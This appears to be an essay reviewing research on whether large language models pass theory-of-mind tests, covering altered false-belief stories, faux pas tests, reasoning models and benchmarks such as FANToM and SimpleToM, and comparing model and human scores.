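*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that people made far more errors. Each of 1,156 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, read one short transfer story and filled in the last word. In half of the stories the character saw the object move, and in the other half he was away. Two more questions checked whether participants remembered where the object started and where it ended up. In all, 513 people got at least one of these wrong, and three-quarters of their wrong answers named neither place, so many of them had probably not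 read the story properly.

Among the 613 people left after all exclusions, 82.7% completed the sentence correctly. GPT-3 (the davinci-002 version) gave the correct place the higher probability in 74.5% of the stories. If the researchers had removed only the people who completed the sentence with neither place, the human score would have been 73.1%, slightly below the model's. With everyone included, it would have been 55.8%. Trott and colleagues had fixed their exclusion rules in advance, and these stricter rules are probably better for estimating what attentive people can do. But the rules make people look somewhat better at the task, because they keep only those who followed the plot.

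Whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers much more than GPT-3's probabilities, a difference that doesn't depend on the total score. GPT-3 also leaned towards the old place when the sentence began "Sean thinks the book is in the" and towards the real place when it began "Sean goes to get the book from the". This supports Kosinski's suspicion that a word like "believes" or "thinks" makes a model more likely to attribute a false belief.

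Chen, Wu and colleagues gave *T@MBENCH* (2024), a multiple-choice test in Chinese and English, to 20 graduate students as a human baseline. The students scored 86.8% on false-belief questions and averaged 85.4% over eight kinds of task. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 beat them on false belief but averaged only 75.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute its false-belief score to the many similar stories that models have seen and the fixed template those stories follow. When a story counted only if every question about it was answered correctly, the students' score fell by 13.6 points and the models' scores by at least 20. Requiring a perfect set of answers, as Kosinski did, therefore lowers human scores too.

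The students did far better than the models on one type of question. In one example, a robot named Tinklo lives on a space station without plants and knows nothing about them. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends to the ground, as if imitating something. Tinklo can't be imitating a flower in the wind or a person smelling a rose, because it has never learned about either, so the best option is another robot bending down to pick something up. The students answered 93.3% of these questions correctly. On the English versions, the November 2023 GPT-4 scored 26.7% and the June 2023 version 3.3%. Chen and colleagues singled out these questions because models did so badly on them, so the scores are a poor guide to GPT-4's general level. But as in the story of the clear bag, the right answer depends on what the character has had a chance to find out, while a strong association in the text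 suggests a different one.

People do worse still when they have to act on what others believe. Judging from the score differences reported in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), people succeeded on about 55% of false-belief tasks that required planning and action. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on just under 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 34%. The difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant. A perfect score is therefore the wrong standard for judging whether a model does as well as people on tasks like these.

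Adults also make a mistake that some models do not. What people know tends to influence their judgments about what others think, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Birch and Bloom showed this in 2007 with a false-belief story set in a room with several containers. Adults who knew where the object really was rated the character as more likely to look there. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the test with language models. At every level of reasoning effort tested, GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character had left the object and 0% to the one it was really in. Other models did less well. One typical error was to choose whichever container now stood where the original one had been, as if the character would remember the location rather than the container.

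Strachan and colleagues offer a reason for such differences. A person taking a false-belief test has to set aside their own view of the facts. A model with no viewpoint of its own may not face this difficulty, which could make the standard test easier for it regardless of how well it understands beliefs. But this difficulty, known as the curse of knowledge, can't explain why people failed the altered stories. It would have pulled them towards the cat's real location, and their errors went the other way.

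### One-sentence edits to the transparent container

None of these human scores is for a story about a clear container with a misleading label. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues write that people had trouble with that story, but the study they cite, by Strachan and colleagues, gave people only transfer stories. Pi and colleagues' own experiment tested models. They edited the story a few words at a time to try to find out which step GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 get wrong. Each edit states one thing that a reader would normally infer. If the edit raises a model's score, the model had probably been missing that inference.

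Pi and colleagues used 14 stories from the set by Shapira and colleagues. In one, a transparent container in the freezer is full of ice cream, but its label says "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, finds it, reads the label and is delighted. The model must complete "She loves eating" with either "ice cream" or "jam". They collected 20 answers per story with the model's randomness turned up, or 280 per edit.

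| What the story includes | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| A transparent container (no edit) | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| A "see-through" container | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| A transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1% | 40.4% |
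| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27.1% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54.3% | 89.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of about 20% means that both models chose the label much more often than not. That score is close to the 18.8% that Pi and colleagues cite for both models from Shapira and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 always answered one of the 14 stories correctly, which raised its average and implies that it was right only about 14% of the time on the other 13.

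The first two edits tested Kosinski's defence that a model might fail because it doesn't understand transparency. They made no significant difference, even when the story said outright that anyone could see inside. An unfamiliar word was therefore not the problem, though the models may still not have understood what being able to see inside meant for Anna.

The models may have treated Anna as paying attention only to the label. Adding that she looks at the container roughly doubled GPT-4's score. The gain could have come from the label no longer being mentioned last, so Pi and colleagues also reversed the two actions. GPT-4 then did nearly as well, which makes the order an unlikely explanation. It still scored below chance on both versions.

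Only the last edit brought GPT-4 close to its performance on ordinary stories. By a measure similar to Kosinski's, it solved 11 of the 14 stories, or 79%. GPT-3.5 reached only 54.3%, barely better than guessing, so it was probably missing something else.

Pi and colleagues then tested other explanations for GPT-4's improvement. The edit had made the story longer and put more words between the label and the answer. The version in which Anna recognises what the container *says* also makes both changes, and it differs from the successful edit only in its last two words. GPT-4 scored 27.1% on it, so neither the extra length nor the word "recognises" can explain much of the gain. However, this control isn't neutral, because it draws Anna's attention back to the label. That may be why GPT-4 did worse on it than when she only looked at the container.

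The version with "visualises" tests whether any mention of Anna's thoughts would have helped. GPT-4 scored 55.7%, well above the 40.4% for looking alone but far below the 89.6% for recognising. This control is also imperfect, because Anna might visualise either the ice cream she can see or the jam named on the label. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a hint that she knows what is inside. Pi and colleagues added both controls after seeing their first results, and tested them only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-3.5 they had been using.

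### Whether the successful edit gives the answer away

If Anna recognises what is inside a container of ice cream, she knows that it is ice cream, so a model that reads this has almost nothing left to work out about her belief. It only has to conclude that someone who is delighted to find ice cream probably likes eating it. The edit may have raised GPT-4's score simply by leaving it much less to infer.

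Whether this counts as removing an auxiliary demand depends on what the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank distinguish between making a test easier and making it purer. Smaller numbers make an arithmetic problem easier. Presenting the same calculation without a story makes it purer, because interpreting a story is a different skill from arithmetic. A change can do both, or it can remove a demand without making the test easier.

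Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" makes the test purer, because vocabulary is not part of theory of mind. Stating that Anna recognises the contents mainly makes it easier. Working out what people know from what they can see is a basic part of understanding their beliefs, so the test should leave that step to the test-taker. Pi and colleagues largely accept this, describing such inferences as arguably crucial to theory of mind. They conclude that the models do more than match patterns but lack the robust ability that people have.

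Hu and Frank's findings are another reason to doubt that the edit merely removed an auxiliary demand. In their experiments, extra demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. If recognising the contents were just such a demand, stating them outright should have helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 gained 32 points and GPT-4 gained 69. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two models and GPT-3.5 may have had several problems at once.

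The edit does show that GPT-4 could disregard the label. Once told that Anna knew what was inside, it answered correctly about nine times in ten, even with the misleading label still in the story. Pi and colleagues argue that superficial similarity to familiar stories can't explain this, since the edited stories are no more like the standard test than the unedited ones. That counts against the simplest kind of pattern matching, in which a model always repeats the label, but GPT-4 could still be following a rule such as "answer with the real contents if the story says the character knows them, and with the label otherwise".

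Pi and colleagues identify the missing inference as the step from looking at a transparent container to recognising its contents. This step has two parts, since Anna has to see the ice cream through the side of the container and then recognise it as ice cream. Their edits go straight from "looks at the container" to "recognizes what is inside", so they don't show which part GPT-4 missed. Kosinski's results suggest it missed the first. When Sam opened an opaque bag and looked inside, GPT-4 usually had her report the popcorn, although no sentence described her recognising it. So GPT-4 could infer that someone who looks inside a container knows its contents, but it may have failed to infer that someone who looks at a clear container can see inside. An edit in which Anna "sees what is inside" would test this.

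### Inferring that someone did not know, and saying so

Another way to find out why a model fails is to keep the story and change the question, as Strachan and colleagues did with the faux pas test. In each story, someone says something hurtful because they don't know or have forgotten a relevant fact. Lisa, for example, insults her friend's curtains without realizing they are new. The GPT models could tell that the remark would hurt, and nearly all their errors were non-committal answers about whether the speaker knew the relevant fact. Only two of 349 responses said the speaker knew.

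Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might produce the right answer without ranking it above the alternatives. Or they might infer that ignorance was the most likely explanation but not commit to it without proof. To test these, the researchers reworded the question to ask whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. A model that couldn't make the inference should still have failed, and one with no preference should have presented both answers as equally plausible. GPT-4's perfect score therefore favours the third explanation. GPT-3.5 also improved, but it failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

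GPT-4's explanations were less impressive than its choices. A typical circular explanation was that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new because she made the remark without realising her friend had just bought them. Strachan and colleagues found that circular explanations were the most common kind of elaboration from both GPT models. Few responses gave a full explanation, such as that the speaker would have been more careful if she had known. Poor explanations leave open whether GPT-4 used the details of the story, though they don't prove that it guessed.

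A model could also have got a perfect score by always answering "didn't know", since this was the right answer in every faux pas story. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, but he is much more confident when he meets Amanda, a former classmate, at a reunion. In the first ending, Amanda tells him she hopes not to see an awkward boy who used to write poetry, so she evidently hasn't recognised him. In the second, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she knows who he is.

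The researchers collected answers from 900 people, each of whom read one version. Like the human participants, GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often after the first ending than after the neutral one, and "knew" more often after the third, so it was using what the speaker had said. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish between the second and third endings, although it had scored higher than people on the original faux pas test. It may have scored high there only because it tends to answer that people don't know things.

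GPT-4 still gave uncertain answers more often than people did. For the neutral endings, 42 of its 90 responses were that it couldn't tell, compared with 28 of 303 from people. That uncertainty seems reasonable, since a question about the bar reveals almost nothing about whether Amanda has recognised Michael. Uncertainty is harder to defend for the endings where the remark implied knowledge. There, 17 of GPT-4's 90 responses were uncertain, compared with none of the 298 from people.

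Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution comes from training meant to stop it from making things up. A reviewer objected that a model this cautious should also have trouble with hints, which leave the real meaning unstated, yet GPT-4 did better than people on a test of hints. Strachan and colleagues replied that a hint can be explained in an open-ended way, while the faux pas question requires a definite yes or no. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it because they had no access to GPT-4's training.

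People don't all agree with the official answers either. In the review file published by Nature Human Behaviour, another reviewer sided with the model on a story about Uncle Tom and an apple pie. The reviewer had heard of a real case in which someone made a similar remark while knowing what kind of cake it was. Only 78.4% of human answers to that story matched the official one, so Strachan and colleagues switched their main example to the story about the curtains, where 92.2% matched.

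People also disagreed about an earlier question in the test, whether anyone had said something they should not have said. The official answer is always yes, but a sizeable minority said no, because the speaker didn't know and so had done nothing wrong. Strachan and colleagues had meant to ask whether the remark could hurt someone, but these people took it as a question about blame. Their answer counted as wrong even though they understood that the speaker didn't know.

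In the transparent-container test, Pi and colleagues gave GPT-4 only two options, "ice cream" and "jam", and it chose the wrong one about four times in five. Its tendency to avoid definite answers can't explain those errors.

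## Retests with larger models and with models that reason before answering

The models that failed Ullman's alterations date from 2023 or earlier, and most of them answered without reasoning first. In his 2025 bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*, De Haan tested newer models on new versions of the alterations. In January 2026 he and his supervisors, Peter van der Putten and Max van Duijn, published the same scores in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested three reasoning models (OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini) and Anthropic's Claude, which they ran with and without its reasoning, or "thinking", turned on.

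Every model got a perfect score on the unaltered Sally-Anne stories. All but Grok-3-mini also did so on the second-order version, which asks what one character believes about another character's belief.

### Ullman's alterations rewritten

Ullman's stories are online together with the right answers, so newer models may have been trained on them. To avoid this problem, de Haan and colleagues wrote a new story for each alteration. In three of them, Jake looks at a shoe box that contains children's toys and has a "nike shoes" label. In one, the box is made of see-through cardboard. In another, a friend has told him to ignore the label, and in the third, he packed and labelled the box himself. In the story about a character who can't read, which is quite different from Ullman's, Jake is driving to Leiden and comes to a road sign.

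In the transfer stories, Adu leaves a flower somewhere and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. In the transparent version, Lin moves it from a clear plastic bag of water to an aquarium. In the "on" version, he moves it from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase.

Each story came with two questions. For each question, a model earned a full mark if its answer and reasoning were both right, and half a mark if its reasoning came close or if it changed its answer when asked to explain it. The table gives the average for each story.

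| Alteration | Claude, thinking | Claude, not thinking | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Jake cannot read | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A friend tells Jake what is inside | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Jake packed the box and wrote the label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Flower in transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
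| Flower *on* the containers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lin phones Adu about the move | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean of all 14 scores | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mean without the transparent and "on" flower stories | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The clearest improvement is on the phone call story. People had passed Ullman's version, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed it. In the retest, all four reasoning models got full marks, even though the story still ends by saying that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which probably misled GPT-4.

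On the transparent and "on" flower stories, GPT-5 earned two half marks and no other model earned any. People also failed these two alterations when Strachan and colleagues tested them. So on the transfer stories, the reasoning models of 2025 passed and failed the same alterations as people, which GPT-4 had not done. However, De Haan and colleagues did not give their stories to people, so nobody knows whether people would also fail these versions.

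People might well do worse on the new "on" story than on the old one. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question is asked. In the rewrite, Adu only comes home and enters the room, so the reader has to assume that he notices the flower on the suitcase. A model that says he will look on the chest may have missed that the flower is in plain view or taken the question to be about the moment he walks in.

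The eighth alteration asks where Lin, who moved the flower, thinks it is. People pass it, so scores on it would have helped here. De Haan and colleagues print the story and its two questions but report no scores.

They also overlook one of GPT-5's errors when they write that models went completely wrong only on the transparent and "on" flower stories. GPT-5 scored zero on one of the two questions about the road sign. According to the sign, Leiden is to the left and Amsterdam to the right, and the question is which way Jake will turn. He can't read the sign, so the story doesn't reveal the answer. GPT-5 presumably had him turn left, as though he had read it. If so, GPT-5, a newer model, repeated the mistake davinci-003 made about Sam, who couldn't read the label on her bag, and did so on a story that looks nothing like the original.

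Each alteration has only one story, so an awkward sentence can decide a score. R1 lost half a mark on the story about the friend's advice, where one question was "Jake is a shoe enthusiast, he is delighted to find it. True/False?" R1's reasoning correctly concluded that Jake knew the box held toys and had no reason to be delighted. But it did not settle whether the sentence was a claim to judge or part of the story, and R1 finally answered "true", treating the sentence as part of the story. Since R1 had inferred Jake's belief correctly, the error came from the question's format, which is an auxiliary demand.

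### Claude with and without thinking

Claude is the only model that the study tested both with and without thinking. Its mean score was 0.71 with thinking and 0.50 without, or 1.00 and 0.70 if the two flower stories that were hard for every model are left out. De Haan and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but it comes from six half marks on four stories, all of which Claude did better on with thinking. If the two modes were equally good, one of them would still score higher on all four about one time in eight.

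The scoring also makes the size of the gain hard to judge. The researchers graded Claude's reasoning when thinking was on, but when it was off they asked Claude to explain its answer, which gave it a second chance. In the version where Jake had packed the toys and written the label himself, Claude with thinking off first answered that he believed the box contained Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer, pointing out that he had just put the toys in, and received half a mark.

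A right answer with weaker reasoning could also get a half mark. Claude without thinking got four full marks and six half marks, and at least one of the half marks followed a wrong first answer. Its first answers could therefore have been right on four to nine of the 14 questions, compared with ten for Claude with thinking, so the advantage of thinking was between one and six questions.

Another test in the study used true-or-false questions about a long story with several layers of "she thinks that he believes". Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without. Many of the questions only require remembering who said what, so some of the benefit of thinking may come from more careful reading rather than better reasoning about what the characters believe.

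### False beliefs where there are none

Results were less favorable on a much larger set of questions. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) gave several models 600 questions from ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of the machine-generated ToMi stories, and scored the false-belief and true-belief questions separately.

The last column of the table shows how often a model treated a character as mistaken, averaged over the two kinds of question. Every wrong answer on a true-belief question is assumed to name the place where the object used to be. A model that was always right would score 50%.

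| Model | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct | Average | Character treated as mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason | 76.0% | 58.0% | 67.0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 82% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% | 74% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 49% |
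| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% | 86% |

o1-preview's average score is 8.5 points higher than that of GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. But o1-preview also treated 64% of the characters who knew the truth as mistaken, compared with 19.5% for GPT-4o. The average doesn't show this difference because it counts both kinds of error equally. A model that treated every character as mistaken, or none of them, would score 100% on one kind of question and 0% on the other, for an average of 50%. The two versions of o3-mini have the same average, but the high-effort version treated far more characters as mistaken.

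A test with only false-belief stories would have made o1-preview and o3-mini look perfect. Someone who sees false beliefs where there are none will also tend to misjudge intention, taking a deliberate act for an honest mistake.

Kim and colleagues suggest investigating whether reinforcement learning causes the trade-off. It can't be the whole cause, because when they merely prompted four ordinary models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5) to reason step by step, all four got better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. More reasoning also doesn't always make the bias worse. Kim and colleagues write that true-belief scores fall as reasoning effort rises, but de Haan and colleagues point out that o1's score rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort.

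The bias isn't universal either. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, scored 27.5% on false beliefs and 90% on true ones. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares dozens of models with people on a range of cognitive tests, reports that models averaged 77% on false-belief stories and 89% on true-belief stories. People scored 98% and 99%, without the gap that models often show in one direction or the other.

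### Conversations and the step that models skip

The gains from reasoning look larger on FANToM, a test built from conversations that people join and leave, so some miss things that others hear. Its strictest score credits a conversation only if the model answers every question about it correctly. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o did this for 11.1% of conversations, R1 for 37.9% and o1-preview for 44.4%. With about 17 questions per conversation, this score magnifies differences much as Kosinski's 16 prompts did. If errors were independent, improving from about 88% to 95% on each question would raise the score from 11.1% to 44.4%.

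This gain did not require training a model to reason. GPT-4o reached 40.7% when prompted to reason step by step, while o3-mini scored at most 1.9% at any level of effort. The reasoning models also needed extra instructions on formatting their answers, and scored significantly lower without them.

To find out what kind of reasoning helps, Kim and colleagues built a procedure called thought-tracing, which follows the Bayesian account of theory of mind. A language model goes through the story one step at a time and writes down what the character has perceived. It then proposes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking and estimates how likely the character's next action would be under each. Hypotheses that explain the action well gain weight, and the procedure drops weak ones when a few hold most of the weight. The model then uses these notes to answer the question.

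With the notes, GPT-4o's average on ParaphrasedToMi rose from 59.5% to 76%, higher than any of the reasoning models. Llama and Qwen improved on both false and true beliefs, which step-by-step prompting alone had not achieved. When Kim and colleagues left out the step about perception, the averages of the three models they checked fell by 13 to 20 points, compared with only two to four when they left out the weighing of hypotheses. They conclude that models tend not to work out what a character has perceived unless something makes them. Pi and colleagues' edits to the transparent container also suggested that models have trouble getting from what is in front of a character to what the character knows.

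Goals remained harder to infer than beliefs. Another of Kim and colleagues' tests describes someone searching a home and asks either what the person believes or what they are looking for. Even o1 scored no higher than 60% on the questions about goals, compared with 94% to 96% on beliefs. With thought-tracing, models often guessed that the person wanted an object they kept coming across and ignoring. A human observer would conclude the opposite, since someone who had found what they wanted would stop searching.

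### Larger, newer and slower models

Larger models do better on false-belief tests, but size alone isn't enough. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a test of second-order false beliefs on models of many sizes. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, giving the real state of affairs instead of the belief. Models with further training to follow instructions passed at about 7 billion parameters and above, and the largest commercial models made no errors. The test used only one kind of story, so it doesn't show how these models would handle altered stories.

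More reasoning does not reliably improve scores either. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on three sets of questions. The reasoning models scored higher in every comparison on ToMBench, the multiple-choice test by Chen and colleagues. They scored lower in every comparison on ToMATO, a set of questions about role-played conversations, and in most comparisons on HiToM, which goes up to fourth-order beliefs. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest.

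Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning tends to collapse on hard questions about minds, but their limit on answer length may be a simpler explanation for part of this. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. Many of these errors could be answers that were cut off before they were finished. This would also explain why a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. The losses on ToMATO are harder to explain this way, though most of them are small.

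Newer models do not always score higher on theory-of-mind tests. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on nine sets of questions about minds, with over 11,000 questions in total. GPT-5.6-Luna, released in 2026, averaged 70.9%, while a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023 averaged 71.6%. The models had to reply with the label of an option, which may not suit a model that does best when it can reason at length.

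Newer models score much higher on FANToM than GPT-4 did. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports a rerun with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All four scored above 60% on the strict measure, with GPT-5.5 highest at 67.4%. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023, and people scored 87.5%. The comparison is approximate because the rerun used a fifth of the material and a language model graded the answers.

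Some of the remaining errors in the rerun are clear failures to track who was present. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard it. This is the reverse of o1-preview's bias, since the model credited Nathaniel with knowledge he didn't have. Other errors are debatable. In another conversation, Collin greets a newcomer, Nina, as Elena, who had heard his story earlier. The model answered that Collin thinks Nina knows the story. The official answer is that he thinks she doesn't, but the model is right if Collin has confused the two women.

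### Why models improved, and why two alterations still defeat them

De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more consistent without giving them a new ability. They rely on a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model reach answers that its base model could already produce some of the time. On this view, older models could often work out what a character believes, but an odd detail or a misleading label easily led them to a wrong answer, and reasoning makes such errors less likely. The gains on FANToM are consistent with this view, because inconsistency lowers scores most on a test where every answer in a set must be correct.

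Claude's reversal about the shoe box doesn't establish that it knew better, even though it found the right answer without any new information. Its second reply began "You're right to question this!", so it had taken "Why?" as an objection. The story has only two plausible answers, and a model that abandons one will usually give the other. To find out whether Claude knew better, the researchers would have to ask "Why?" just as often after right answers and see whether it abandoned those too.

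A more direct test would give a base model many attempts at each story and check whether at least one is right. De Haan and colleagues recommend this test but did not run it. Testing Claude without thinking can't replace it, because Claude has had much more training than a base model. The base models that failed second-order false-belief tests at every size are only a small difficulty for the theory, since they might still have succeeded in a few attempts out of a hundred.

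Steadier reasoning doesn't explain why the transparent and "on" stories barely improved. Claude's reasoning about the flower on the suitcase suggests one explanation. Claude listed the events correctly, including that Lin had moved the flower from the top of the chest to the top of the suitcase. Then it called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, without considering whether he would see the flower when he came in. Claude seems to have recognised the plot and stopped checking the details, though this is a summary of its reasoning and may leave out what decided the answer.

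De Haan and colleagues doubt that recognition explains much, because it can't account for the improvement on other kinds of test. That is a reasonable argument for taking the models' correct answers seriously, but it doesn't account for their wrong ones. Recognition would also explain why o1-preview got every false-belief question right and most true-belief questions wrong. Answering by recognition can't be a fixed habit, though, because all four reasoning models passed the phone-call story, which follows the same familiar plot.

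The models may have passed some alterations because they had seen Ullman's versions in training. Rewriting the stories guards against memorised wording, but several of the new stories keep the old structure, and the flower stories reuse whole sentences. The pattern of results is better evidence against this explanation, because Ullman's paper explains all eight alterations, and a model that had learned the answers from it should have done well on the transparent and "on" stories too. This argument will be weaker for future models, because the new stories and the graded answers are now also online.

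De Haan and colleagues prefer to explain the two failures by the models' lack of visual experience. People can picture Adu walking into the room and see that the flower is in view, while a model has to infer this from a chain of facts about transparency, surfaces and lines of sight. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar argument about Ullman's clear bag, pointing out that a model that has learned about the world only from text has never seen one.

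Three results count against this explanation. All the reasoning models did well on the see-through shoe box, which also depends on what Jake can see. GPT-5 accepts images as well as text, and in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* it did as well on an illustrated false-belief test as on the written one, yet it scored zero on the flower *on* the suitcase. People also failed the same two alterations, despite having ample visual experience.

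A better explanation may be that some of the stories don't state what the character can see or has learned. The shoe-box story adds "so you can see what is inside", and in the phone-call story, Lin tells Adu about the move and Adu believes him. The transparent and "on" stories contain no such statement. The reader has to infer that Adu sees the flower, while the last sentence, about what he doesn't know, suggests that he doesn't. Kim and colleagues found that models skip this step, from a scene to what a character perceives in it, unless something prompts them. The question also becomes ambiguous here, which could be why people fail.

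Adding the sentence "Adu looks around the room" would help to separate these explanations. Models that failed because the question was ambiguous should then pass, while models that can't work out what a person would see should keep failing until the story says that Adu sees the flower. GPT-3.5 still failed Ullman's transparent version when John looked around carefully, but no one seems to have published the same check on a reasoning model. There also seems to be no published retest of Ullman's alterations on a model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the newest models still make these two errors.

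## Tests of whether models can use what they say about minds

An altered story usually ends with a question about what a character believes or where he will look. A model that answers correctly might still not use that belief for anything else, such as judging what the character did or deciding what to do itself. Psychologists assume that a person who knows Sally expects to find her marble in the basket can also use that knowledge to help her or trick her. Several groups have tested whether language models can too.

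### From what someone knows to what she will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three separate questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable, given that she did. Mary isn't aware of the mould, so she will pay, and paying is reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model has to work out that Mary can't see into the can.

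The set has 1,147 stories in ten kinds of everyday situation, such as buying second-hand goods or carrying a closed bag. Language models wrote the stories. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three human checkers all agreed that the character would take one action only if unaware of the problem and the other only if aware of it. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows scores for seven of the 21 models, including some that Gu and colleagues added later.

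| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o scored 15.3%, far below chance, so it was not guessing. It nearly always answered that the character didn't know about the problem, and then usually judged her as if she did. The word "reasonable" is slightly ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whatever Mary knows. But when Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, including GPT-4o, none scored above 30%.

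The first column probably overstates some models' ability. The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 91.8%, while a version three times its size scored 62.1%. The lack of true-belief controls may also have raised o1-preview's score, since that model tended to treat characters as mistaken in Kim and colleagues' tests, though o1 had the same tendency and scored much lower here.

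The larger models could use the character's ignorance when reminded of it. When Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer about the character's awareness back into the prompt, GPT-4o's score on predicting actions rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On judging the action, Claude's score rose to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's rose only to 42.2%.

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step helped less, raising its score on actions to 62.8%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake, without considering how the neighbour could know about it. When told to think carefully about what each person is aware of, GPT-4o scored about 87% on both actions and judgments. Its main problem was therefore that it didn't take into account what the character knew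 unless prompted. Kim and colleagues had found much the same with what characters perceive.

Gu and colleagues also collected one human answer to each question about 50 of the stories. People's accuracy fell much less from one question to the next than the models' did.

### Whether the answers fit together

A person's predictions and explanations come from the same understanding of minds, so they should agree with each other. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's predictions and explanations agree. They required the model to apply the same principles throughout, even if its understanding was unlike a human's.

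In Muchovej and colleagues' first set of scenarios, Jason stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the real contents, what Jason believes is in each container and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which one he will open. The researchers tested all 243 combinations. Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes, so "box" is the right answer 85% of the time. A simple rule-based model that combined beliefs, desires and effort matched GPT-4o's predictions better than any version with a part missing, including one that always answered "box".

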